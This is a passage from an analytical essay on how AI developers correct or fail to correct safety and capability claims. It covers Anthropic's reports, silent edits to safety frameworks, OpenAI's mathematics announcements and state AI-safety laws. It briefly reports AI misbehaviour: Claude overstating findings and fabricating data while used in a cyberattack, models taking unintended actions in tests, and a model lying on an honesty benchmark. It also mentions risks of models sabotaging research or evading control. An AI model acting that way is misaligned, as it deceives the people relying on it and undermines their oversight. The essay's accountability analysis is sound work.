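The Next Web notes that most press coverage led with a different change in the same report, Anthropic's higher rating for the risk from misaligned models. The higher rating isn't a correction by ICMJE's standard, because it was a new judgment about the present, and Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the old rating. Readers who saw only the headlines would have learned that Anthropic had become more cautious, but not that one of its earlier safety claims had been wrong.

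Anthropic also had to withdraw an assurance about its training. More than once, it believed it had stopped nearly all the errors that exposed its models' chains of thought to grading, the same kind of error that OpenAI reported, and then found more. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic estimated that the errors affected 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. After several such discoveries, the evidence can support the claim "we have fixed every case we know of" but not "we have fixed almost all of them."

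The August report may contain an overclaim, published with a warning about it. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The model's review called the section it examined candid and largely faithful, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair and published them. It said two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time. A journal editor would normally want the passage fixed before publication. Still, readers of the review can discount the passage, which is more than most companies offer.

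### A wrong number in the espionage report

Correcting a number is much easier than correcting a risk rating. On November 13, 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It reported that a group Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. According to the report, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack.

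Anthropic first reported that a cyberattack had made "thousands of requests per second". The next day it changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original wording made the attack sound perhaps a thousand times faster. Anthropic added a dated note to the same page, in which it called the first figure an error and quoted both versions. It didn't explain how the mistake had happened. Otherwise, the correction was close to what a journal would publish, and it appeared sooner than most journal corrections do.

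Kevin Beaumont and other security researchers had a larger complaint, that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the internet addresses, file fingerprints and similar traces defenders use to look for the same attacker in their own systems. Without them, outsiders could not confirm the attack or test how much of it Claude had done. Anthropic said in the report that it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, who may have received more detail. It also acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data during the operation, which is a reason to doubt that the attack ran as smoothly as "80% to 90%" implies.

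The correction did not address this complaint. Anthropic could fix the misstated speed in one line, but only Anthropic could check the estimate of how much of the work the AI did. Correcting the speed promptly may even have made the estimate look more carefully checked than it was. A journal editor could respond to readers' doubts about unavailable data by publishing an expression of concern, but nobody has that role for a company's website.

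### How often companies change safety frameworks without saying so

Both of those corrections were public. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines how much companies change without telling readers by comparing successive versions of their safety frameworks with their own accounts of the changes. Twelve developers had published frameworks, and seven of them had issued at least two labelled versions.

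Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result. For example, changing "we will" to "we may" is material, but renumbering a section isn't. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's changelog or announcement would learn of it.

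Eight of the revisions came with such an account. They contained 392 material changes, of which the companies clearly announced 140. They only partly announced another 134, by naming the general kind of commitment without saying what had changed or in which direction. They did not mention the remaining 118 at all. This gives two rates:

strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 ≈ 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 ≈ 30%

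The rates for individual revisions vary a lot.

| Revision | Form of the company's account | Material changes | Not clearly announced (strict) | Not mentioned at all (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
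| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |

A long explanation can still be incomplete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and discussed at length why the company was loosening its commitments, but it did not mention that Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had 358 words and the lowest strict rate in the table.

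OpenAI had promised in its first framework to "continue to enable external research and government access". Version 2 kept only an optional clause about outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention this change in any of the changelog's twelve items. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It changed this to at least every twelve, which it described in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence". Meta was more explicit about a bigger change, writing that its response to high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

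The Google DeepMind example is closest to an overclaim. One of the company's thresholds had referred to AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version referred only to "historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, although this one had become vaguer. Readers no longer know which years to compare or roughly how much acceleration counts, so any later claim that a model is below the threshold is harder to check.

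Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu could trace across all twelve revisions, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This count leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

Companies also described weakenings less clearly, failing to clearly announce 70% of them, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, so companies mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings. The people who write a changelog may be more interested in what they have added.

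These percentages depend on many judgments about wording. Zhu was the only human coder and used Claude models for the first pass and most of the checks, including for the frameworks of Anthropic, Claude's developer. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Two other Claude models agreed only moderately with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change. Their agreement was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the strict rate to 49%. It seems safe to say that companies fail to clearly explain around half or more of their material changes, but the share they never mention is much less certain.

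Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, does most of this automatically. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. Zhu traced one of these revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries left out or blurred two. But redlines mark a corrected date and a weakened promise in the same way. For two of the five changes, a reader could see that the text had changed but not whether the commitment had become stronger.

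### How outside trackers find silent edits

Readers don't have to rely on the companies' accounts if somebody keeps the old versions. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Trackers of this kind save copies of a document and record the differences between them, but a person has to decide whether a difference matters. Zhu describes the Watchtower as the closest earlier effort, but the Watchtower doesn't calculate how much change companies leave out of their accounts or test whether its own judgments are consistent.

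Zhu also stored a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file's contents do, which makes it easy to show later that two documents with the same name are different. Companies had replaced nine files without changing the version number. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname. The exception was Meta, whose framework had covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. In a replacement file from March 2025, Meta deleted "match or", which narrowed the whole framework's scope, but kept the version number at 1.1.

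Anyone tracking changes to a document needs a saved copy of the earlier version. Fourteen of Zhu's files came from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that stores old web pages. Zhu could not retrieve three known earlier versions of Anthropic's compliance framework, a separate document written with regulation in mind. Anthropic publishes a changelog for the framework but has withdrawn the old texts, so nobody outside the company can check the changelog against them. ICMJE's archiving rule would prevent this.

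Trackers can also only check published text. The February risk rating was wrong from the day Anthropic published it, but comparing documents could not have revealed that the filters were off. The public depends on the company to find and admit errors like that.

### Why open correction can make a company look worse

People may take a company's published corrections as a measure of how many mistakes it makes. But the number they see depends on three things:

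published corrections = errors made × share found × share disclosed

A company can disclose more errors than another while making fewer. Suppose one company makes ten errors, finds eight and discloses all eight, while another makes twenty, finds five and discloses one. The first company made half as many errors but looks worse because it disclosed eight times as many. Deleting a claim without explanation, as happened with an OpenAI post about Erdős problems, also keeps the number of disclosed errors low.

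Anthropic has already faced some criticism because of what it disclosed. After it answered questions from Congress about unintended actions its models took during tests, Rep. Casar's office wrote in a follow-up letter that what the company did disclose was "troubling on its own terms". The earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office also argued that nothing in the company's answer suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This criticism is fair, and the office could not have made it if Anthropic had said less.

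Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them. His opinion of the company improved slightly, on the condition that it was not leaving out the worst. Readers can't check this. Anthropic removed one incident entirely from the public report, and the Mythos 5 review judged that incident to be among the most informative about whether the models are aligned. The Next Web observed that Anthropic's rivals had not published anything comparable about their own safeguards, which could mean that those safeguards worked better or that the rivals had looked less hard for problems.

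Journals have tried to make corrections less embarrassing. Retraction with republication lets an honest author replace a flawed paper without being grouped with frauds. COPE's revised guidelines also allow a notice to credit the outsider who raised the problem. AI companies could easily adopt both practices. They would help most with errors that outsiders report, since a company that expects fair treatment has less reason to argue or stay silent.

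Even careful researchers can end up measuring only the companies that publish accounts of their revisions. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for it, and the headline figures exclude its 88 material changes. Counting those changes as unannounced would raise the strict rate from 64% to 71% and the lenient rate from 30% to 43%. The figures also exclude Anthropic's redlined revisions, although they are the best documented in the sample. A ranking based on the published rates would therefore omit xAI and judge Anthropic only on the two revisions it explained less completely.

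## OpenAI's mathematics claims, from a deleted post to an outside committee

OpenAI's announcements about mathematics are claims about capability, not safety, but outsiders can check them much more thoroughly than a risk rating. The checks changed a lot in two years. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a test score four months before anyone independent published one. By November 2026, a committee of outside experts was examining one of its proofs before the public could read it.

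### The o3 score on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems, which can take experts hours or days to solve. The research institute Epoch AI created it and runs the tests. In a December 2024 livestream, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every model on the market scored below 2%, while OpenAI's new o3 could get "over 25%". Chen added that o3's score was in "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to a report reposted by Business Ghana. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on an answer.

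OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch published its own results on April 18 (Crouse, *OpenAI's o3*, 2025). According to Dataconomy (2025), o3 scored about 10% in Epoch's testing.

Several differences could explain the gap. OpenAI had used a version of o3 with more computing behind it than the one it released, and its test set-up probably differed from Epoch's. The problems differed too, because Epoch used a later private set, which has 290 problems according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Bad luck is not a plausible explanation. If the released model could really solve 25% of such problems, the standard error of its score on 290 of them would be

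√(0.25 × 0.75 / 290) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points, and Epoch's result was about six times that far below 25%.

Chen mentioned the compute settings, so the original sentence was defensible. It became an overclaim when people shortened it to "o3 scores 25%", because customers got a different version of o3. As with METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, the number meant little without the test conditions.

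OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, and admitted that it had not communicated clearly enough about the relationship. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. Most contributors had believed that only Epoch would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that the institute should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership from the start.

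OpenAI had verbally promised Epoch not to train on the problems. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it broke the promise, but outsiders had no way to check. Epoch also kept a separate set of problems hidden from OpenAI, which was better protection because OpenAI couldn't train on problems it had never seen.

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped*, put the best FrontierMath score at 94% by September 2026.

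### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. In early 2023 another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, began collecting them on a website, mostly for personal use, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). "Open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, as The Decoder explained.

In October 2025 the OpenAI researcher Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then overclaimed by dropping "listed as open" and writing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes all three posts.

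This check took very little work. A single earlier solution is enough to refute the claim that a problem was unsolved, and GPT-5 had already found the solutions. Bloom could reply without access to OpenAI's systems or anyone's approval. But the check depended on luck, because Bloom, who knew what "open" meant on the list, happened to see the post. Few claims in a system card can be checked this easily by an outside expert who happens to read them.

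Sherwood News reported that Weil admitted he had misunderstood Sellke's post and deleted his own false one. The public admission was better than a silent deletion, but by journals' standards the notice should appear on the original, which was gone. The claim survives in other people's articles, such as Olson's (2025) Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*. Olson went too far in the other direction, writing that the model had copied answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". By Sellke's account, GPT-5 had found published solutions, and it was Weil who presented them as new. OpenAI could truthfully have said that GPT-5 did something useful by finding ten solutions that the keeper of the list had missed.

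OpenAI was more careful in February 2026, when it published a model's answers to ten research problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) calls them "proof attempts" and notes that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In May, an OpenAI model overturned a long-standing assumption about another Erdős problem, on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that this time mathematicians from several institutions, including Bloom, reviewed the proof, and nine people wrote a companion paper.

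The 2025 mistake doesn't show that AI can't solve open problems. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that about 10,000 AI agents had resolved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The agents proved that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Two weeks later, the company reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind these agents had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

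### What a proof checker guarantees

OpenAI's evidence for the Navier–Stokes result included a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof contains the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument as code. Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and what came before. The answer is yes or no, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, and anyone can download the file and rerun the check without having to trust the model that wrote the proof.

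The kernel's step-by-step check gives a much stronger guarantee than ordinary review, because a reviewer who finds no mistake may have missed one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, a mathematician used GPT-6 Pro to repair a proof, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong with it. OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof.

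But the guarantee covers only what someone has written in Lean. When OpenAI released a large batch of results in October, it shared formal versions of "many of the proofs". *What the Machine Invented* (2026) reviewed the release and found that some results had no Lean proof, while others had Lean proofs only for supporting lemmas or companion results. OpenAI's wording was accurate, but a reader who remembers only that OpenAI checks its mathematics by computer will think some of these results were checked when they were not.

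Lean also can't check whether a theorem means what its title suggests. In July 2025, Washburn, a newcomer to a Lean discussion forum, asked for feedback on a formal proof of the "Yang-Mills existence and mass gap", the name of another million-dollar problem (*New Member*, 2025). The 9,250 lines contained no "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a missing step, but the argument started from Washburn's own framework, called Recognition Science. Lean's kernel can confirm that the theorem follows from the definitions, but a physicist has to judge whether those definitions describe the standard Yang-Mills theory.

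The same problem can arise when the definitions are standard. OpenAI first described its Navier–Stokes result on a press call, before publishing a proof, according to The Next Web. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* found that the published version narrowed the claim. In the theorem, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official prize rules allow this, so OpenAI did resolve the problem as posed. But it did not prove that the equations can blow up without an outside force, which readers might easily take "the equations blow up" to mean.

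A Lean file contains no evidence about who deserves credit for a proof. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who had been working on related equations. OpenAI wrote that it had not seen their work before they released it. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that the participants disagree about what they said to one another in private.

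### The committee on Yang–Mills

After that dispute, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead created an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). It has nine unpaid members, publishes its recommendations and has no decision-making power at any company. One member, Hairer (2026), wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they had signed nothing that limits their public statements apart from confidentiality requirements, whereas METR has often had to accept much tighter terms.

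OpenAI drew on the group's advice for its October 6 release. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company added rules for revising and citing the papers, and it published statistics on how many problems the model had attempted. On October 26 it took a new approach to three more discoveries. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as "raw research data" and announced that outside experts would act as "shepherds", each organising a group to make sense of a result.

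One of the three concerned Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong force that holds quarks together inside protons. "Pure" Yang–Mills theory includes the force-carrying particles but not the quarks. Physicists have used such theories successfully for decades, but nobody had rigorously constructed the quantum version in four-dimensional spacetime. The Millennium Prize problem requires that construction and a proof of the "mass gap", which roughly means that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's model proved the first part. The second was still open on December 1, according to *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* (Antipov, 2026).

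The Nobel laureate physicist David Gross chaired the five-member committee that examined the proof. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had written the prize problem's official description with Edward Witten (Jaffe and Witten, in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*), so the committee was well placed to judge whether OpenAI had solved the problem it claimed to have solved.

The committee published a positive assessment on November 10 and described what it had learned in a statement on November 25. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can determine whether a formal proof is valid. The hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first the two did not quite match, because OpenAI's formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory the model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory.

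A theorem can be too weak to support a claim even if its proof is perfect. Suppose it states that a theory with five properties exists. If a simpler theory also has them, the theorem doesn't establish which of the two the model has built. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. So the announcement was true, but it initially went slightly beyond the formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim, and rerunning Lean would not have revealed the gap.

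The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. The omission is unfair to the people who did that work. It also affects the capability claim, because the more of the construction humans had already worked out, the less the proof shows about what the model can do alone.

The committee's acceptance covers less than OpenAI announced. OpenAI's heading was "Existence of quantum chromodynamics and completions of the Standard Model", and quantum chromodynamics includes quarks. By November 25 the committee had assessed only the first submission, on pure Yang–Mills theory, which has no quarks. It released the rest of the material that day, marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems. Acceptance also does not mean that people understand the proof. Two days after the positive assessment, the news item *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила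 физиков в тупик* (Antipov, 2026) reported that nobody could fully make sense of it.

OpenAI announced the result two weeks before the committee confirmed it, and readers had no proof in the meantime. Mathematicians pressed the committee to publish, but in early November it was still withholding a 1,147-page written proof (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). Douglas and colleagues defended a short, fixed delay because it lets reviewers release a result together with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. But they thought the group applying a delay shouldn't also set it, and they promised not to withhold further material until physicists had discussed the policy openly. The simplest remedy would have been for OpenAI to wait for the committee before announcing anything.

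### From a theorem to "risk is low"

No company could put "the risk from this model is very low" through Lean and get a comparable guarantee. Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and people who disagree about AI risk mostly disagree about the premises. Suppose a developer estimates the risk of a catastrophe from sabotage as

P(catastrophe) = P(model attempts sabotage) × P(attempt leads to catastrophe)

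If the first probability is 1% and the second is 10%, the risk is 0.1%. If the first is really 20%, the risk is 2%, twenty times as high. Lean would accept the multiplication in both cases, so the developer would still have to justify the 1% with tests, records of how people use the model, and judgment.

A proof also contains all of its own evidence, but the evidence for a risk rating is scattered through a company's systems, and much of it is secret. Unlike a proved theorem, a rating can go out of date when the company releases a stronger model or gives an old one more access.

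Formal proof might help with narrow claims about software, such as that a program sends every message through a safety filter. Someone would still have to confirm that the proof describes the system in use. A setting had turned off Anthropic's filters for its contractors, and a proof about the filter's code would not have revealed that unless it also covered the setting.

The checks the committee did by hand are easier to copy. Its members wrote down what a theory must satisfy to count as Yang–Mills theory and tested the submission against that, instead of accepting the developer's version of the test. Reviewers of a risk report could likewise state, before they see the results, which findings would rule out a rating of "low". This would be harder than in physics, where the committee could start from standard definitions, because reviewers would have to defend their own definition of low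 risk.

A safety reviewer could also easily adopt the committee's labels. If a developer makes ten claims and the reviewer has examined three, the developer should label the other seven "unassessed" wherever it mentions the review. Statistics like OpenAI's on attempted problems would also be useful in safety reports. "Testers found no way past the safeguards" means much more after a thousand serious attempts than after ten, and a developer can usually publish the number of attempts without revealing the methods.

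OpenAI accepted all of this scrutiny voluntarily. Hairer warned that AI companies can ignore the advisory group and will try to use whatever it says to their advantage. The Yang–Mills committee could delay the release of a proof but could not stop OpenAI from announcing one.

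## State laws against false safety statements

Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has allowed the state attorney general to seek fines from large AI developers that mislead people about catastrophic risk. This gives the state more leverage than the mathematicians who checked OpenAI's proofs, whom the company was free to ignore. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

### What SB 53 forbids

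SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits them from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their frontier models pose or how they manage it. A large frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million a year, also may not mislead people about its implementation of, or compliance with, its safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework".

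The ban isn't limited to official documents, so it also seems to cover a blog post or a spokesperson's reply to a reporter. But it covers few subjects. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists three kinds of catastrophic risk:

- a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
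- it evades the control of its developer or user

In each case, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The ban probably does not cover OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol "remains strong" at not overwriting users' data, or test scores in mathematics. It also would not cover a developer that built an equally dangerous model with less computing.

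The section doesn't define "materially false or misleading". In US securities law, a statement is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and a court might adapt that test. The court would then have to decide whose view counts, since customers, legislators and nearby residents read safety claims for different reasons. Anthropic said that none of its 16 survey participants thought a model met the threshold, which was inaccurate about one of them. A court could easily find such an error too small to be material.

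The ban also differs from a ban on overclaiming. If a company calls a risk "very low" on weak evidence and happens to be right, the rating isn't false. The company could still have misled readers about how strong its evidence was, but that would be harder to prove.

### The good-faith exception

The law exempts statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest belief doesn't protect a company that had no reasonable basis for it.

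Anthropic's February 2026 rating of its weapons risk is a useful test case for the law, assuming the rating concerned models large enough to be covered. Nothing suggests that the company knew its filters were off for contractors, so it could probably show good faith. It is less clear whether the rating was reasonable. Anthropic had described the report as covering its activities "as a whole", and a court could ask whether a careful company would have checked every platform before writing that, though it could also decide that no company can check everything.

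A company would find it harder to use the exception for a claim it repeats after finding a problem. But section 22757.12 only forbids making a misleading statement and doesn't require a company to correct an old one. If Anthropic learned of the gap in April and left the February rating on its website until August, the state might have to argue that leaving a statement online counts as making it.

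California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that misleads the public breaks the law but doesn't face this fine.

According to the Assembly committee, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by adding the good-faith exception, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that a $1 million penalty does little to deter a company valued at $730 billion, as OpenAI was.

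### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks edits to AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the framework.

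The dispute is about misalignment safeguards, which protect against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

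OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the group had misread it. In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI said the extra safeguards are necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

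If the Midas Project is right that the safeguards were missing, whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on how one reads the rule and on what the model can do.

| Reading of the rule | The model lacks long-range autonomy | The model has it |
|---|---|---|
| Every model rated High for cybersecurity needs the safeguards | OpenAI broke the framework | OpenAI broke the framework |
| Only a model that also has long-range autonomy needs them | OpenAI followed the framework | OpenAI broke the framework |

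OpenAI is right in only one of the four cases, but its critics would have trouble ruling that case out. They would have to show either that the second reading is wrong or that the model has an ability that OpenAI has no definitive test for. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI recommended the new model for "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution", but added that users can steer the model while it works, so the two descriptions don't quite contradict each other.

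OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to cause harm on its own. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Encode and the Midas Project both have an interest in seeing the law enforced, but anyone can compare their reading with the text.

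The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI published its clarification together with the model, when it already knew that the model was High. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, noted that SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. OpenAI could have amended the rule before the release, and the law would have required it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

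The system card is also a problem. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", and acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. This admission helps OpenAI's case that it wasn't hiding anything, but someone who read only the introduction would have been more reassured.

### How vague wording protects a company

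The attorney general could bring two claims on these facts: that OpenAI made a misleading statement about its compliance, and that it failed to comply with its own framework, which SB 53 punishes separately. The good-faith exception would apply to the first claim, so OpenAI could win even if the court preferred the stricter reading, as long as its own reading was honest and reasonable. The exception covers only statements, so on the second claim OpenAI would have to persuade the court that its reading was right, or at least that it hadn't broken the rule.

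Vague wording helps developers in both cases. Courts often interpret an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. A similar rule for safety frameworks would give developers a reason to write clearly, but the parts of SB 53 on frameworks and penalties don't include one.

A numeric threshold leaves much less room for argument. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Outsiders could still see that the score exceeded the threshold, so the only dispute left was over which models it covered.

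Developers also help decide when they must publish a new report. SB 53 requires a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, when a developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it determines whether a modification is substantial. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that the mode ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done further safety tests.

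A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers from the timing that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, though only Google's records could confirm or refute this. If Gallagher is right, the spokesperson's first answer was wrong, and users had a new frontier model for seven days without a report on it.

In February, the California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation of OpenAI. Prosecutors have good reasons for this policy, but it means the public can't tell whether the office is investigating or has dropped the complaint, and other developers don't learn which reading of a framework the state accepts.

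### What New York and Illinois add

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same ban and good-faith exception as California's law. It requires slightly more detail in safety frameworks. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The added detail could make a company's later claims of compliance easier to check.

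New York also weakened its law before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation (it had been $10 million) and $3 million for any later one (it had been $30 million). The changes to the ban on false statements were more mixed. According to the National Law Review, the earlier version covered only documents produced under the Act and only statements that a developer knew to be false or misleading, but it also covered omissions. The amended ban covers statements made anywhere and doesn't require the state to prove knowledge, but it no longer mentions omissions. A half-true statement could still count as misleading, but if a company says nothing at all, the state would have to rely on the separate duties to publish.

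Illinois went further by requiring audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits required from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
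| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Who receives confidential risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management and homeland security agency |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

Congress could override all three laws. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws but did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification.

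### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency reports, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls.

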